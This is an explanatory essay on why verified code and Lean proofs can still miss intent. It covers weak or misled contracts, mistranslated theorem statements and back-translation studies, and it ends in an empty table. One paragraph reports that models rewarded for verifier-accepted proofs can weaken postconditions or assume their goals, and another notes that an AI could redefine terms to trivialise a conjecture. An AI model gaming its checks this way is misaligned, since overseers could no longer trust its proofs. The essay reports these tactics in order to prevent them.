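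Contracts with more content, such as the logical contract in the table above, can still be too loose. GPT-4 wrote a Dafny version of that contract with a second clause that forbids repeats in the result, and expert reviewers labelled it "strong". Yet for [1,2,3] and [2,3,4], the empty list satisfies this contract, because it has no repeats and no elements that could be missing from either input. A verifier would accept a program that always returns an empty list. Lahiri corrects the contract by replacing "implies" (⇒) with "if and only if" (⇔), so that the result must contain every element that is in both lists. Only [2,3] and [3,2] then pass for these inputs.

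The clause about repeats forces the answer [2] for [2,2] and [2,2,5], although someone comparing two shopping baskets might want [2,2]. The request had left open how to handle repeats, and GPT-4 resolved this by adding the clause.

A first attempt at a contract for sorting often has a similar gap. It requires each number in the result to be no larger than the ones after it:

∀i, j (i < j ⇒ result[i] ≤ result[j]).

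Suppose a sorting function's contract requires only that no number in the result be smaller than the one before it. For the input [3,1,2], the correct result [1,2,3] satisfies this, but so do [], [7,8] and [0,0,0]. Requiring the result to be as long as the input rules out [] and [7,8] but not [0,0,0]. Also requiring every number in the result to come from the input rules out [0,0,0] but not [1,1,1]. The contract has to require the result to contain the same numbers as the input, each occurring the same number of times.

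Contracts written by models can accept wrong results. *VerusEval* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) shows a generated contract for a function that returns the shortest list in a collection. The contract requires the result to be as short as the shortest list, but doesn't require it to be in the collection. If the collection contains [1,2] and [3], the contract accepts [9].

Some specifications deliberately leave out part of what the code should do. Fan and colleagues' C function is supposed to add a value to the end of a list, but its contract requires only that the function return a list without loops when given one. A function that returned the list unchanged would satisfy this. The contract is adequate for showing that the function handles memory safely, but a user who saw only the word "verified" would probably expect the value to be in the list.

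Training can also push models towards empty proofs. If a model earns a reward for every proof that the verifier accepts, it can earn more by changing what it has to prove. Ma and colleagues list three ways to do this: weaken the postcondition until it is trivially true, tighten the precondition until it excludes the difficult inputs, or tell the verifier to assume what should be proved. When they trained models with feedback from a verifier, they compared the specification in each submitted program with the original, and scored any program with an altered specification below a partial proof that kept the original. They also penalised unproved assumptions.

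With the specification fixed in this way, the share of programs that passed verification rose from 56.3% to 100% after training, measured on SWE-Proof tasks held back from training. In a harder version of the task, the agent also had to repair the real project, and its repairs passed the project's own hidden tests for 72.5% of the issues. The proofs in SWE-Proof are about a separate program that models the required behaviour, so they do not guarantee that the repair itself is correct.

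### When the agent writes its own contract

A fixed specification helps only if someone has already written a good one. Often the agent has to write the specification as well as the program and the proof.

In *Verified but Vacuous*, Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026) examined what the proofs from such a process establish by reproducing an existing method in which a model writes a program in Dafny, the verifier checks it and a compiler turns it into Python. Claude Opus 4.7 wrote ten programs for each of the 164 short programming problems in HumanEval, and the verifier accepted 99.1% of them. Of the accepted programs, 94.7% had no postcondition, 3.4% had postconditions that did not refer to any separately defined specification, and only 1.9% had one that did. On two other sets of problems, this last figure was 2.7% and 2.3%.

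Without a postcondition, the verifier can still prove useful properties, such as that the program always finishes, but not that the program does what the problem asks. The method's prompt may be the main reason for the missing postconditions, because its example program has none. The example instead has a list of expected results, which Dafny assumes during the proof and tests only when the program runs. On HumanEval's standard tests, 92.6% of the programs passed, so the verifier's 99.1% was, by luck, not far off as a measure of correctness.

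Vempaty and colleagues caution that a contract with no link to a separate specification is not necessarily empty. Their check looks only for a name, so it can fail a complete specification written directly into the program, such as `r == 2 * x`, and pass a postcondition that refers to a separate definition that is true of everything. The 1.9% therefore reflects how programs are organised as much as the value of their proofs. The 94.7% is easier to interpret, since a program without any postcondition has no contract on its output to assess.

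Tying the postcondition to a separate definition does not guarantee much either. In one of their examples, the task is to return the largest number in a list, and the postcondition refers to a definition called `MaxCorrect`. That definition accepts any non-negative number, so the proof succeeds even though the program returns 0 for [5,3,7].

Vempaty and colleagues used their own system, which rejects any component without a tie and produces Rust programs, to see how often tied contracts fail. On one set of problems, 11.5% of 1,080 fully verified programs failed hidden tests, and on another, 14.8% of 1,545 did. Incomplete contracts are an obvious possible cause, but errors in the tests or in the translation from Dafny to Rust would have the same effect. Passing the tests also did not show that a contract was good. Of the 1,316 verified programs in the second set that passed the hidden tests,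 only 535 also passed stricter checks, one of which runs the postcondition on right and wrong outputs.

### Contracts that copy the fault

An agent that writes the contract after the program may describe what the program does instead of what the user asked for. Suppose a shop owner asks for a 10% discount on orders of £100 or more, but the program gives the discount only on orders above £100. It then charges £100 for a £100 order instead of £90. A contract that matches the request would expose the mistake, but if the contract repeats the mistake, there can be a valid proof that the program meets it.

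Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?*, tested three models on 1,403 human-written C programs for 500 programming-contest problems. Of the programs, 903 gave wrong answers. Each model received the problem and the program, with no hint that the program was faulty, and wrote a contract. The table uses the discount example to illustrate four classes of outcome for the faulty programs, and also shows what happened to the rest. Percentages are shares of all 903.

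| Outcome | Verifier's result | What the discount contract might require | GPT-5.4-mini | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek-v4-pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Rejects the program | 10% off from £100 upwards | 24.6% | 26.0% | 24.3% |
| Wrong | Rejects the program | £10 off from £100 upwards | 11.4% | 17.3% | 12.1% |
| Misled | Accepts the program | 10% off only above £100 | 5.3% | 3.0% | 4.0% |
| Weak | Accepts the program | A price no higher than before | 3.9% | 0.7% | 3.7% |
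| Other | Either | Something too complex to classify | 9.1% | 33.6% | 12.8% |
| Invalid | None | Nothing, because of a syntax error | 45.7% | 19.5% | 43.2% |

The models rarely wrote a contract that accepted a faulty program. When they did, the contract was more often misled (it accurately described the wrong program) than weak. For GPT-5.5, 27 of 33 such contracts were misled. Misled contracts are harder to catch because they can be detailed and strict, so a check for empty contracts will not find them.

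A verifier can reject a faulty program even when the contract is wrong. When GPT-5.5 wrote a contract with valid syntax, the verifier rejected the faulty program 95% of the time, but only 32% of these contracts were correct. The verifier also rejected most of the correct programs. When the models saw both the problem and a correct program, only 18.5% of their contracts led to a successful proof. A user who learns that verification failed therefore cannot tell whether the fault is in the program, the contract or the proof.

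Hiding the program from the model that writes the contract would prevent it from copying the program's faults, but it makes proofs harder. For correct programs, contracts written from the code alone led to a proof in 22.7% of cases, compared with 9.3% for contracts written from the problem and the function's inputs and output, without the rest of the code. For example, one problem defines a shape recursively, with each size based on the one before. GPT-5.5 wrote a recursive contract when given the problem, and the verifier could not prove it. When given only the code, the model copied the code's formula into the contract, which the verifier accepted at once.

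Wang, Chen and colleagues also tried a compromise. The model first wrote the contract from the problem alone, then saw the program and revised the contract with feedback from the verifier. This raised the share of correct contracts for faulty programs from 25.0% to 29.5%. However, GPT-5.5's correct contracts fell slightly, from 256 before revision to 251 after.

The study probably understates how well current agents can handle syntax and proofs, because the models had their reasoning mode switched off and the verifier was limited to 30 seconds. It may overstate how well they capture intent, since contest problems are much more explicit than most requests. The contract classifications are also approximate. Wang, Chen and colleagues classified each contract by running it on up to 40 test cases to see which right and wrong results it accepted, and these classifications agreed only moderately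 with human judgement.

Formal contracts also did worse than HoarePrompt, a method in which a model reasons through the program step by step in ordinary language and then judges whether it meets the requirement. With GPT-5.5, HoarePrompt reached a balanced accuracy of 0.91, where guessing would give 0.5. The best formal method reached 0.31. The scoring was stricter for the formal methods, which got no credit for rejecting a faulty program using a wrong contract. Even so, a proof attempt with an unreliable contract seems to be worse evidence than a careful reading by the same model.

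### Testing the specification itself

A verifier takes the contract as given, so researchers have looked for ways to test contracts separately. Lahiri describes one method, scoring with mutants, in which a contract should accept the correct outputs and gets a higher score the more altered outputs it rejects.

For the earlier inputs [1,2,3] and [2,3,4], the correct output is [2,3]. Five possible mutants of that output are [], [2], [2,3,4], [2,2,3] and [3,2]. GPT-4's contract for common elements rejects only [2,3,4] and [2,2,3], so it scores two out of five. The corrected contract rejects all but [3,2], so it scores four out of five. Accepting [3,2] is right if the user does not care about order, so a full score is not always the aim, and somebody has to decide which mutants are wrong.

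This kind of scoring can catch errors that human reviewers miss. In the evaluation that exposed GPT-4's contract, it found three contracts that reviewers had mislabelled and two that contradicted their intended meaning because of copying errors. Its main weakness is the choice of mutants. A high score means little unless the mutants resemble mistakes that people and models actually make.

VerusEval adds a comparison with a reference contract. Suppose the reference has the precondition P₀ and the postcondition Q₀, and the generated contract has P and Q. Wang, Jiang and colleagues ask the verifier to prove four implications:

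P₀ ⇒ P, P ⇒ P₀, Q ⇒ Q₀ and Q₀ ⇒ Q.

If it proves all four, the contracts are equivalent. If Q ⇒ Q₀ is false, the generated contract accepts some output that the reference rejects, like the list [9] above. If P₀ ⇒ P is false, the generated contract leaves out some input that the reference covers. A stricter precondition weakens the contract, because the program can do anything on the inputs left out. A failed proof, however, only suggests that an implication is false.

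Wang, Jiang and colleagues had five models, since overtaken by newer ones, write contracts and proofs for 762 tasks. The verifier accepted 7,081 of the 13,716 results, but only 42.3% of the accepted contracts passed all three checks on their meaning. A search for empty contracts flagged 104, a set of tests flagged 1,672, and the comparison with the reference flagged 3,765. Empty contracts were rare here, unlike in the Dafny programs that Vempaty and colleagues examined, but these models were explicitly told to write a contract.

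A language model acting as judge gave much higher scores. Accepted contracts averaged 0.93 out of 1 when it compared them with their programs, and 0.78 when it compared them with the reference contracts. A judge that infers the intent from the program will tend to miss any fault that the program and the contract share.

Tests also missed a good deal. Of the contracts that passed every available test, the verifier could prove only 63.2% equivalent to the reference. To see what the tests missed, Wang, Jiang and colleagues made 943 altered versions of good contracts, each tighter or looser in a known way. The tests caught 82% of them, including 391 of the 394 with a tighter precondition and 334 of the 415 with a looser postcondition, but none of the 72 with a tighter postcondition.

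The tests did not expose the overly strict postcondition because their expected outputs came from running a program that already satisfied it. Suppose someone wants duplicates removed from a list of numbers and does not care about the order, but the contract requires the original order. If the program that supplies the expected outputs happens to keep that order, every test will agree with the contract. Nobody will notice that the contract is too strict until a verifier rejects a correct program that returns the numbers in a different order.

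Reference contracts can also have gaps. When several models write contracts that are stronger than the reference in the same way, the reference may be too weak. Wang, Jiang and colleagues used this and other warning signs to select 61 references for review, and judged that 36 were probably defective. More than half of those 36 lacked a necessary requirement. For example, the reference for finding the smallest number in an array did not require the result to be in the array, although all 11 accepted contracts for this task, from five different models, did. According to a comment in the reference, the requirement was lost when the contract was translated from Dafny.

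## Theorem statements: when the proof is right and the question is wrong

The same doubt about specifications arises in mathematics, even with no program involved. Autoformalization is machine translation of ordinary language into a formal language, often from a mathematician's English into Lean, a language for writing definitions, theorems and proofs. A small part of Lean, the kernel, checks every step of a proof. Once the kernel accepts a proof, the main remaining question is whether the Lean statement means what the mathematician meant.

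The checker can also have bugs. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) presents a short, invalid proof that Lean accepted because of a bug, which Lean's developers have since fixed. Fixing a bug in the checker protects every theorem, but a wrong theorem statement stays wrong until someone who knows the subject reads it.

### Erdős problem 124

In November 2025, Aristotle, an AI system from the company Harmonic, wrote a Lean proof of an open problem posed by Paul Erdős. The problem is number 124 on the website where the mathematician Thomas Bloom collects the many questions Erdős left unsolved.

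To see what it asks, take the numbers 3, 4 and 7 and list the powers of each, starting from 1:

- 1, 3, 9, 27, ...
- 1, 4, 16, 64, ...
- 1, 7, 49, 343, ...

The problem starts with any set of whole numbers d, all at least 3, for which the fractions 1/(d − 1) add up to at least 1. It lists the powers of each d and asks whether every sufficiently large whole number is a sum of entries from these lists, using each entry at most once. For example, 3, 4 and 7 meet the condition because 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/6 = 1, and 33 can be written as 1 + 9 + 16 + 7 using their powers.

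A harder version cuts off the beginning of each list. Without the three 1s, no sum equals 33. "Sufficiently large" allows some gaps like this, and the difficulty is to show that they eventually stop. The harder version also requires that the starting numbers have no common factor, because if they were all even, every sum would be even.

With the 1s included, the proof takes a few lines. It uses a known result, Brown's criterion, about a list of whole numbers in increasing order that starts with 1. If each later entry is at most one more than the sum of all the entries before it, then every positive whole number is a sum of entries. Merge the lists of powers into one and pick any entry x. The powers of d that are smaller than x add up to at least (x − 1)/(d − 1). Adding this up over all the starting numbers gives at least

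(x − 1) × (sum of the fractions 1/(d − 1)) ≥ x − 1,

so the criterion holds. There are no gaps at all, even among small numbers.

Erdős and three co-authors posed the harder version in a 1996 paper, but Erdős asked the easier one in two problem collections from 1997. Mindplex's *Harmonic’s AI Aristotle claims solution to historic math puzzle* quotes the mathematician Terence Tao, who explained that Erdős had "omitted a key hypothesis", which nobody noticed until Boris Alexeev of Harmonic ran Aristotle on the problem. Alexeev believed that the Lean statement was faithful to the conjecture on Bloom's website, or slightly stronger, and agreed that the 1996 problem was still open.

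In *Erdos 124 AI Solution* (Nguyễn, Buzzard and Xue, 2025), a discussion among Lean users, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard first asked for someone who knew the Erdős problems to confirm the statement "before everyone goes crazy". Bloom replied that Aristotle had correctly proved a problem that Erdős asked in at least one source, but not the one in the original paper.

The Lean statement was therefore faithful to the 1997 text. It is harder to say whether it matched Erdős's intent. Bloom speculates that Erdős may have known the easy solution and miswritten the question. But the 1996 paper does not mention that solution, which is weak evidence that its authors had overlooked it. Erdős died in 1996, so no one can ask him what he meant.

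Other mathematicians now decide what Erdős meant. According to Quanta Magazine (2026), Bloom had been working out the most sensible version of Erdős's unclearly stated problems since he started the website. Google DeepMind's *Erdős Problem 124*, part of a public library of conjectures in Lean, gives both versions of that problem, which differ in k, the lowest power allowed, and in the condition about common factors. When an AI system solved problem 728 in January 2026, Tao described the solution as in the spirit of the problem, "as reconstructed by the Erdos problem website community".

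### One missing word

In problem 124, a literal translation made the theorem too easy. A literal translation can also make a theorem false, as an example from *The Faithfulness Gap* (Mohammad and Sheikh, 2026) shows. The extreme value theorem is usually stated as "Every continuous function on a compact set attains its maximum." A compact set of real numbers is one that is bounded and includes its boundary points, such as all numbers from 0 to 1, with 0 and 1 included. A faithful Lean version looks like this:

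```
theorem attains_max (K : Set ℝ) (f : ℝ → ℝ)
    (compact : IsCompact K)
    (nonempty : K.Nonempty)
    (continuous : ContinuousOn f K) :
    ∃ x ∈ K, ∀ y ∈ K, f y ≤ f x
```

The first line introduces a set K and a function f. The next three lines are the hypotheses, and the last is the conclusion that K contains a point x where f is at least as large as at every point y in K.

If the translator leaves out the line `nonempty`, Lean still accepts the statement as well formed. But the empty set is compact, and any function is continuous on it because it has no points where continuity could fail. The conclusion then requires a point x in a set that has none, so the statement is false. Mohammad and Sheikh classify this as a missing hypothesis, although the English sentence also omits the word "nonempty", which mathematicians supply without thinking.

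Now suppose the translator keeps all the hypotheses but swaps the two halves of the conclusion:

`∀ y ∈ K, ∃ x ∈ K, f y ≤ f x`

This means that for every point y there is a point x at which f is at least as large. It is always true, because x can be y itself. The proof needs neither continuity nor compactness, and the result does not establish that f has a maximum.

Trying to prove the theorem would probably expose the missing hypothesis, since no proof exists, but not the swap, because the proof succeeds at once. A reviewer might be suspicious of a famous theorem proved in one line without its hypotheses, but problem 124 shows that an unexpectedly short proof can also answer a question that someone really asked.

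### How often translations drift

Mohammad and Sheikh took a random sample of 400 outputs from a leading, unnamed autoformalizer and had people label the errors. They report that 19% of its translations of graduate-level analysis changed the meaning. Four kinds of error, including reordered quantifiers ("for every" and "there is") and missing hypotheses, accounted for 94% of the cases.

They also propose an automatic check. It generates related statements, called probes, and uses Lean to check which of them follow from the translation and which imply it. A faithful translation should have the same relationships to the probes as the original theorem. They report that the check caught 89.6% of the errors they had deliberately introduced and wrongly flagged 3% of faithful statements. At the same rate of false alarms, a language model acting as judge caught 63.3%, and checking whether Lean could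 prove the statement caught 41.2%.

Mohammad and Sheikh define a translation as faithful if Lean can prove it equivalent to an accepted version. This definition has a serious problem. It makes any two theorems that Lean can prove equivalent, since each can be proved without assuming the other. The swapped statement above would therefore count as a faithful translation of the extreme value theorem. In practice, the prover gets only 30 seconds and a limited set of methods for each question, so it may fail to find such proofs. The reported success then depends partly on the prover being weak. The 19% figure comes from human labels, so it does not have this problem.

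Other collections suggest that the rate depends heavily on the material and the translator. In *LEAN-GAP* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026), an agent translated all 1,966 exercises from a graduate algebra textbook and could retry after each error message from Lean. For 95.5% of the exercises, it produced at least one statement that Lean accepted. A language model judged only 51.2% of the files fully faithful and another 38.4% partly faithful. Lee and colleagues did not calibrate this judge against experts, so its percentages are rough, but the gap between being accepted by Lean and being faithful is large.

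Some exercises have no obvious faithful translation. One asks for the order of each element in arithmetic modulo 12, meaning the fewest copies of a number that add up to a multiple of 12. GPT-5 translated this into a theorem that already contained the answers (12 for the number 1, 6 for the number 2 and so on). The theorem is true, but the exercise asked students to find the orders, and the theorem only requires a proof that the given ones are right.

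### Finding the phrase that went wrong

A single verdict on a whole theorem does not show which part to fix. To build the FaithAlign benchmark for *Aligning Faithfulness for Theory-Scale Autoformalization* (Feng, Mao and colleagues, 2026), four experts in Lean and mathematics spent about eight person-months linking phrases in 460 mathematical texts to the corresponding pieces of Lean. They labelled each of the 4,982 links as faithful or unfaithful, and a second annotator reviewed every item. The benchmark contains 296 unfaithful translations, but this is not an error rate, because the items come from a mix of existing collections.

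One of its examples comes from a linear algebra textbook that says early on that **F** stands for either the real or the complex numbers. A later theorem relies on this convention without repeating it. The Lean version in ProofNet, a widely used benchmark, covered only the complex numbers. Experts had released it as the correct answer, but other experts later judged it unfaithful. To see the error, a reader has to connect a symbol in the Lean code with a convention from much earlier in the book.

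Feng and colleagues tested eight language models on the benchmark. The best, GPT-6 Astra, judged whether a translation had any fault with a balanced accuracy of 93.1%, but it found every fault in only 34.3% of the faulty translations, and in only 4.5% of those with two or more faults. Most of the faults it missed were in phrases it had never linked to the code. Someone who corrects the one error such a model reports could easily assume that the translation is now right.

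In a second test, Feng and colleagues withheld the surrounding text. In 85 cases this left the meaning ambiguous, with the translation faithful on one reasonable reading and unfaithful on another. GPT-6 Astra recognised the ambiguity only 28.2% of the time and otherwise gave a definite verdict. When given context that settled the meaning, it judged the translation correctly under both readings in 96.9% of these cases. A reviewing model may therefore approve the translation of an ambiguous request without mentioning the ambiguity.

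### Who reads the statement

Where the statement matters, experts still read it. Lee and colleagues require two people to approve each exercise before it enters their collection, and found this the most laborious part of the work. So far they have completed 430 of the 1,966 exercises.

*FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) describes a benchmark of 68 conjectures, all open in August 2026, which AI systems have to prove or disprove in Lean. Fifty of the Lean statements came from Google DeepMind's library. Software translated the other 18, and Bloom reviewed each one. Where Erdős had left several possible questions, Bloom chose the one that best captured the "spirit" of the problem, usually the hardest.

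The choice of reading can decide the result. Adamczewski and Bloom mention an earlier project in which an AI agent worked on problem 741, which involves the density of a set of whole numbers. Density is the share of numbers up to some limit that belong to the set, as the limit grows. This share may keep rising and falling, so mathematicians also use upper density, the highest level it keeps returning to, and lower density, the lowest. The word "density" in the problem could mean any of the three. For one part of the problem, the agent disproved the conjecture for exact density and proved it for upper density, but the question remained open for lower density.

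Once Bloom has approved a statement, a program called Comparator accepts a proof only if its theorem is identical to the approved one. Comparator also compares every definition the theorem depends on, because an AI system could otherwise leave the wording alone and redefine "density" to make the conjecture trivial. By the end of October, people or AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 conjectures, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* page (2026). Bloom had to judge only once what each question should be, however many systems attempted it.

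The same division of labour works for very long proofs. In 2026, Anthropic used a team of AI agents to prove Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean, in 13 million lines. The people involved wrote no Lean except the theorem itself, which took one line, as Anthropic reports. The theorem is that if n is at least 3, no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy

aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ.

Anyone who remembers school algebra can check a translation of this. The main trap is the word "positive", because 0³ + 1³ = 1³.

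The agents wrote the intermediate theorems themselves and checked one another's statements. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem* adds that the system kept an ordinary-language description of each theorem, which helped agents find and reuse earlier results. If an agent mistranslated an intermediate theorem but still proved it, the final result would be safe, because the kernel checks that the whole argument reaches the stated goal. But a mathematician who wanted to use an intermediate theorem elsewhere would have to check its statement too.

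The classification of finite simple groups is much harder to state. The company Axiom Math announced a machine-checked proof of it in October 2026. Finite simple groups are the building blocks of finite symmetries, roughly as prime numbers are the building blocks of whole numbers. The theorem gives a complete list of them, made up of several infinite families and 26 exceptions called the sporadic groups. To check the statement, a reader has to understand the definition of everything on the list. *Formal Abstract of the CFSG* (van Doorn, 2019) was an early Lean version of the statement, without a proof. It defined most of the sporadic groups by generators and the equations they satisfy.

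A proof catches some mistakes in these definitions, because if the list lacked a group, the theorem would be false and nobody could prove it. But a definition that was too broad would make the theorem easier to prove. If "sporadic" accidentally covered every finite simple group, the proof would be trivial. Definitions can also be correct but not very useful. In a discussion of how to state the theorem, Carneiro and Commelin (2024) mention definitions that identify a group only as the simple group of a certain enormous size. Commelin wanted people to write the statement by hand even if AI wrote the proofs.

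### Why software is harder

Mathematicians can keep their statements short because they share definitions. The extreme value theorem can be stated in five lines of Lean because `IsCompact` and `ContinuousOn` are already in Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics. Many other theorems use the same definitions, so a mistake in one definition would probably cause trouble elsewhere, and a reader who has understood a definition can rely on it in other theorems.

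This advantage shrinks when the library lacks the necessary definitions. Buzzard noted in 2025 that Mathlib could not yet express the Birch and Swinnerton-Dyer conjecture, a famous open problem, because it lacked definitions of the two quantities that the conjecture equates. *MathAtlas* (Patel, Arias and colleagues, 2026) tested mostly small, open models on material from 103 graduate textbooks. The best model translated 9.8% of theorems and exercises into well-formed, faithful Lean, according to an automatic judge. On about 700 entries that depended on the longest chains of definitions, the best result was 2.6%.

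Most software is closer to those 700 entries than to Fermat's Last Theorem. Specifications for real projects, such as those in SWE-Proof, are long, and many of their terms have meaning only within one project. Mathematicians largely agree on what a compact set is, and thousands of them could notice a wrong definition. But an agent that has to define "has not paid" for the owner of a small firm has no library to take the definition from, and the owner may be the only person who could tell that it is wrong.

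## Back-translation for readers who do not know the target language

The owner of the small firm cannot read SQL, but she could read an English description of the query and compare it with her request. Translating the target text back into the language of the request is called back-translation, and people have long used it with human languages. A doctor writing instructions for a Chinese-speaking patient is often a monolingual checker, someone who can read the original but not the translation.

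*Beyond General Purpose Machine Translation* (Deng, Mehandru and colleagues, 2022) describes an English instruction that told a patient to "hold the kidney medicine" until they had spoken to their kidney doctor. Google Translate produced a Chinese sentence telling the patient to keep taking the medicine. A doctor who knows no Chinese cannot see the mistake, but would notice it at once if somebody translated the sentence back into English.

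### Brislin's procedure

The method owes its popularity largely to the psychologist Richard Brislin, who needed to prepare the same research materials in several languages. For *Back-Translation for Cross-Cultural Research* (Brislin, 1970), 94 bilingual people at the University of Guam, representing ten languages, translated or back-translated six essays. *Rethinking Back-Translation for the Cross-Cultural Adaptation of Health-Related Questionnaires* (Coulthard, 2013) describes the procedure in detail.

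The researcher first writes a text that is easy to translate, with simple sentences, no metaphors, and repeated nouns instead of pronouns. One bilingual person translates it, and another translates the result back. The second translator must not have seen the original, because someone who knew it could reproduce it even from a bad translation. The researcher then compares the two versions in the original language and discusses any differences with both translators. If a phrase is hard to translate, the researcher can change the original.

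If the two versions match, this suggests that the translation is good, but Brislin saw three ways in which a match could mislead:

- Both translators may treat two words as equivalent when they are not. If one always turns "friend" into "amigo" and the other always turns "amigo" into "friend", any difference in meaning between the words disappears.
- The first translator may keep the grammar of the original. This makes the text easy to translate back, but useless for questioning people who speak only the target language.
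- The back-translator may make sense of a bad translation and so hide the fault.

The last of these, the repair flaw, gets worse as back-translators become more skilled. Suppose the Chinese instruction is so garbled that it reads like "kidney medicine stop, kidney doctor speech until". A skilled back-translator will work out what it must mean and write a clear English sentence. The doctor approves that sentence, and the patient receives the garbled Chinese. A very literal back-translation would expose the fault, but it would also make many good translations look clumsy.

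The evidence for back-translation is weaker than its reputation suggests. It is still the "gold standard" for translating questionnaires that patients fill in, according to Bennett in *Reviewing Translated Scales*. *Assessing the use of back translation* (Behr, 2017) examined records from the 2012 European Quality of Life Survey. When additional people repeated the comparison between the original questions and the back-translations, they did not consistently find the same faults. Native speakers' checks of the translations themselves showed that back-translation had uncovered some real problems but had also raised quite a few false alarms and missed many problems. Behr and Hanke (2019) consider it especially problematic as the only check on quality.

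Coulthard, a medical translator, wants to abandon back-translation. He had two expert translators translate a health questionnaire and discuss their drafts, then had one draft translated back. The back-translation revealed no new problems and missed many that the experts had discussed. This was a small demonstration by someone with a professional stake in the answer. It also offers little to people who have no expert to ask, which is usually why they want a back-translation.

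### Round trips through a machine

Free online translators let anyone translate a text into another language and back with a few clicks, and judge the system by the result. Somers (2005), in *Round-Trip Translation*, tested whether this works. He used five systems to translate four texts of about 100 sentences each into another language and back. He scored the results with BLEU, which measures how many words and short phrases a translation shares with a reference translation. The scores for the outward translation and the round trip were unrelated, with a correlation of −0.04. Another measure of word overlap gave a correlation of 0.61, which Somers still considered too low to be useful. Round trips were no better at showing which texts were hard to translate.

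In one of his examples, a system turned "tit for tat" into "melharuco para o tat", which is meaningless in Portuguese, and then back into a perfect "tit for tat". When the systems of the time could not analyse a phrase, they translated it word for word or left words unchanged, and both are easy to reverse. Conversely, an acceptable Italian translation of "Select this link to look at our home page" came back as "Selections this connection in order to watch our Home Page".

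Somers admitted that his scores rewarded shared words even in sentences that made no sense, so human judges might have found round trips more informative. Aiken (2010) quotes a later study that combined several translation systems to reduce the effect of any one system's errors, but still rejected round trips as a measure of quality.

Current language models give a different result. Skorobogat, Prabhu and Bethge (2026), in *Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss*, compared round-trip scores for six models with users' ratings of those models on a public website. The rank correlation was 0.94, which for six models means that the two rankings differed only in the order of two neighbouring models. The researchers also tested phrases chosen to be difficult for round trips. Models told to translate faithfully generally reproduced awkward wording instead of repairing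 it.

This is good evidence that Somers's negative result no longer holds for comparing systems, but it does not show that a round trip is reliable for a single sentence, such as one instruction from a doctor. An average over many texts can rank models correctly even if individual errors often disappear in the back-translation, as long as they disappear about equally often for every model.

### Writing a message in an unknown language

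In human experiments, back-translation has had mixed effects. In *Backtranslation Feedback Improves User Confidence in MT, Not Quality*, Zouhar, Novák and colleagues (2021) asked 52 English speakers to write messages for web forms, such as a special request to a hotel. A machine translated each message into Czech or Estonian, and participants could reword their English as often as they liked. The researchers randomly varied whether participants saw a back-translation, highlights on words that the machine might have mistranslated, suggested paraphrases, some combination of these, or none. Participants rated their confidence from 1 to 5, and Czech and Estonian speakers later rated the translations.

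Across 2,486 messages, back-translation raised confidence by 0.6 points but did not significantly change quality. Confidence correlated only weakly with quality (0.14). Deng and colleagues note similar findings elsewhere, in which the mere presence of extra information made people trust a system more, even when the information suggested that the system might be wrong.

Rewording sometimes helped. The machine translated "English" in "I teach my son English" as the Czech word for an Englishman, and changing it to "English language" fixed the error. But when another participant replaced "has expired" with "is out of date", the new translation described an identity card as obsolete.

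All this effort may have achieved so little because participants drifted from the original message as they reworded it. When those with only a back-translation reworded a message, the translation matched their English better by 0.33 points on the five-point scale, but their English matched the message they were supposed to send less well, by 0.24 points. The translation was not significantly closer to that message than before. Zouhar and colleagues suggest that the raters may have been too strict about harmless rewording. Even so, people can easily end up changing what they say to suit the translator.

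### Doctors and discharge instructions

Mehandru, Agrawal and colleagues (2023), in *Physician Detection of Clinical Harm in Machine Translation*, gave 65 doctors who knew no Chinese the simpler task of deciding whether to hand a translation to a patient. The researchers took 28 sentences from real emergency department instructions and deliberately included many that were likely to be mistranslated. Three bilingual doctors had judged whether each translation was adequate and how much harm it could do.

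All participants first judged the translations without help. Then 35 of them saw back-translations. The other 30 saw a quality score, which was a label for whether the translation kept all, most or only some of the meaning. A program chose the label by comparing the English with the Chinese.

Back-translations were much better than labels at exposing dangerous mistakes. A faulty translation of "The orthopedic surgeons drained your knee" was rejected by 91% of the doctors who saw a back-translation, compared with 37% of those who saw a label. For an instruction about two antibiotics, the figures were 94% and 53%. The labels were sometimes misleading. The program gave its best label to two of the nine translations that the bilingual doctors considered at least moderately harmful.

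Labels improved overall performance more than back-translations did. To measure performance, Mehandru and colleagues added points for correct decisions and subtracted them for wrong ones, using more points when the doctor was more confident. The score rose from 11.2 to 19.6 with labels, but the rise from 7.9 to 8.6 with back-translations was not significant. Doctors who saw back-translations did worse on the adequate translations, perhaps because Google Translate made new mistakes when translating back into English. This trade-off may be worthwhile for medical instructions, since rejecting a good translation does less harm than handing over a dangerous one.

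### Asking questions about a translation

Reading two similar sentences and spotting the difference takes concentration. Ki, Duh and Carpuat (2025), in *AskQE*, propose a method that directs the reader to particular facts. For the kidney instruction, it would work roughly like this:

1. A language model lists the facts in the original, such as "The patient should hold the kidney medicine". Another program discards any fact that contradicts the original.
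2. A language model turns the facts into questions: "What should the patient do with the kidney medicine?"
3. The model answers each question from the original: "Hold it."
4. Google Translate translates the Chinese back into English.
5. The model answers the same questions from the back-translation: "Keep taking it."
6. The user sees the questions and both sets of answers in a table, or a program combines them into a score.

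With N questions, the score is

(1/N) × (D₁ + D₂ + ... + D_N),

where each D measures how similar the two answers to one question are. In a simulation with no human users, Ki and colleagues used the score to accept or reject medical translations. The decisions agreed with professional translators' annotations in 75.75% of cases, compared with 68.85% for a score that compared the original and the back-translation directly. This advantage depends on how one compares the answers, because another measure of similarity gave only 63.77%.

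AskQE has trouble with changes of emphasis, such as "small" becoming "very small", and with added details that the context already implies. It also has the repair flaw, because if the back-translation silently corrected "keep taking" to "hold", both answers would agree. Ki and colleagues assume that a good translation system rarely hides errors this way and at worst adds new ones, which would make the method too cautious.

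They then tested the tables on people in *Should I Share this Translation?* (Ki, Duh and Carpuat, 2025), recruiting 73 English speakers with little or no Spanish and analysing the answers of 72. Participants read 20 sentences of COVID-19 guidance with Spanish translations and decided whether each translation was safe to share with a neighbour. Bilingual annotators judged ten of the translations safe. The researchers had introduced errors into the other ten, mostly by altering or omitting part of the meaning. Participants decided first without help and then with one of four aids.

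| Aid | Accuracy without the aid | Accuracy with the aid | With the aid, on safe translations | With the aid, on faulty translations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
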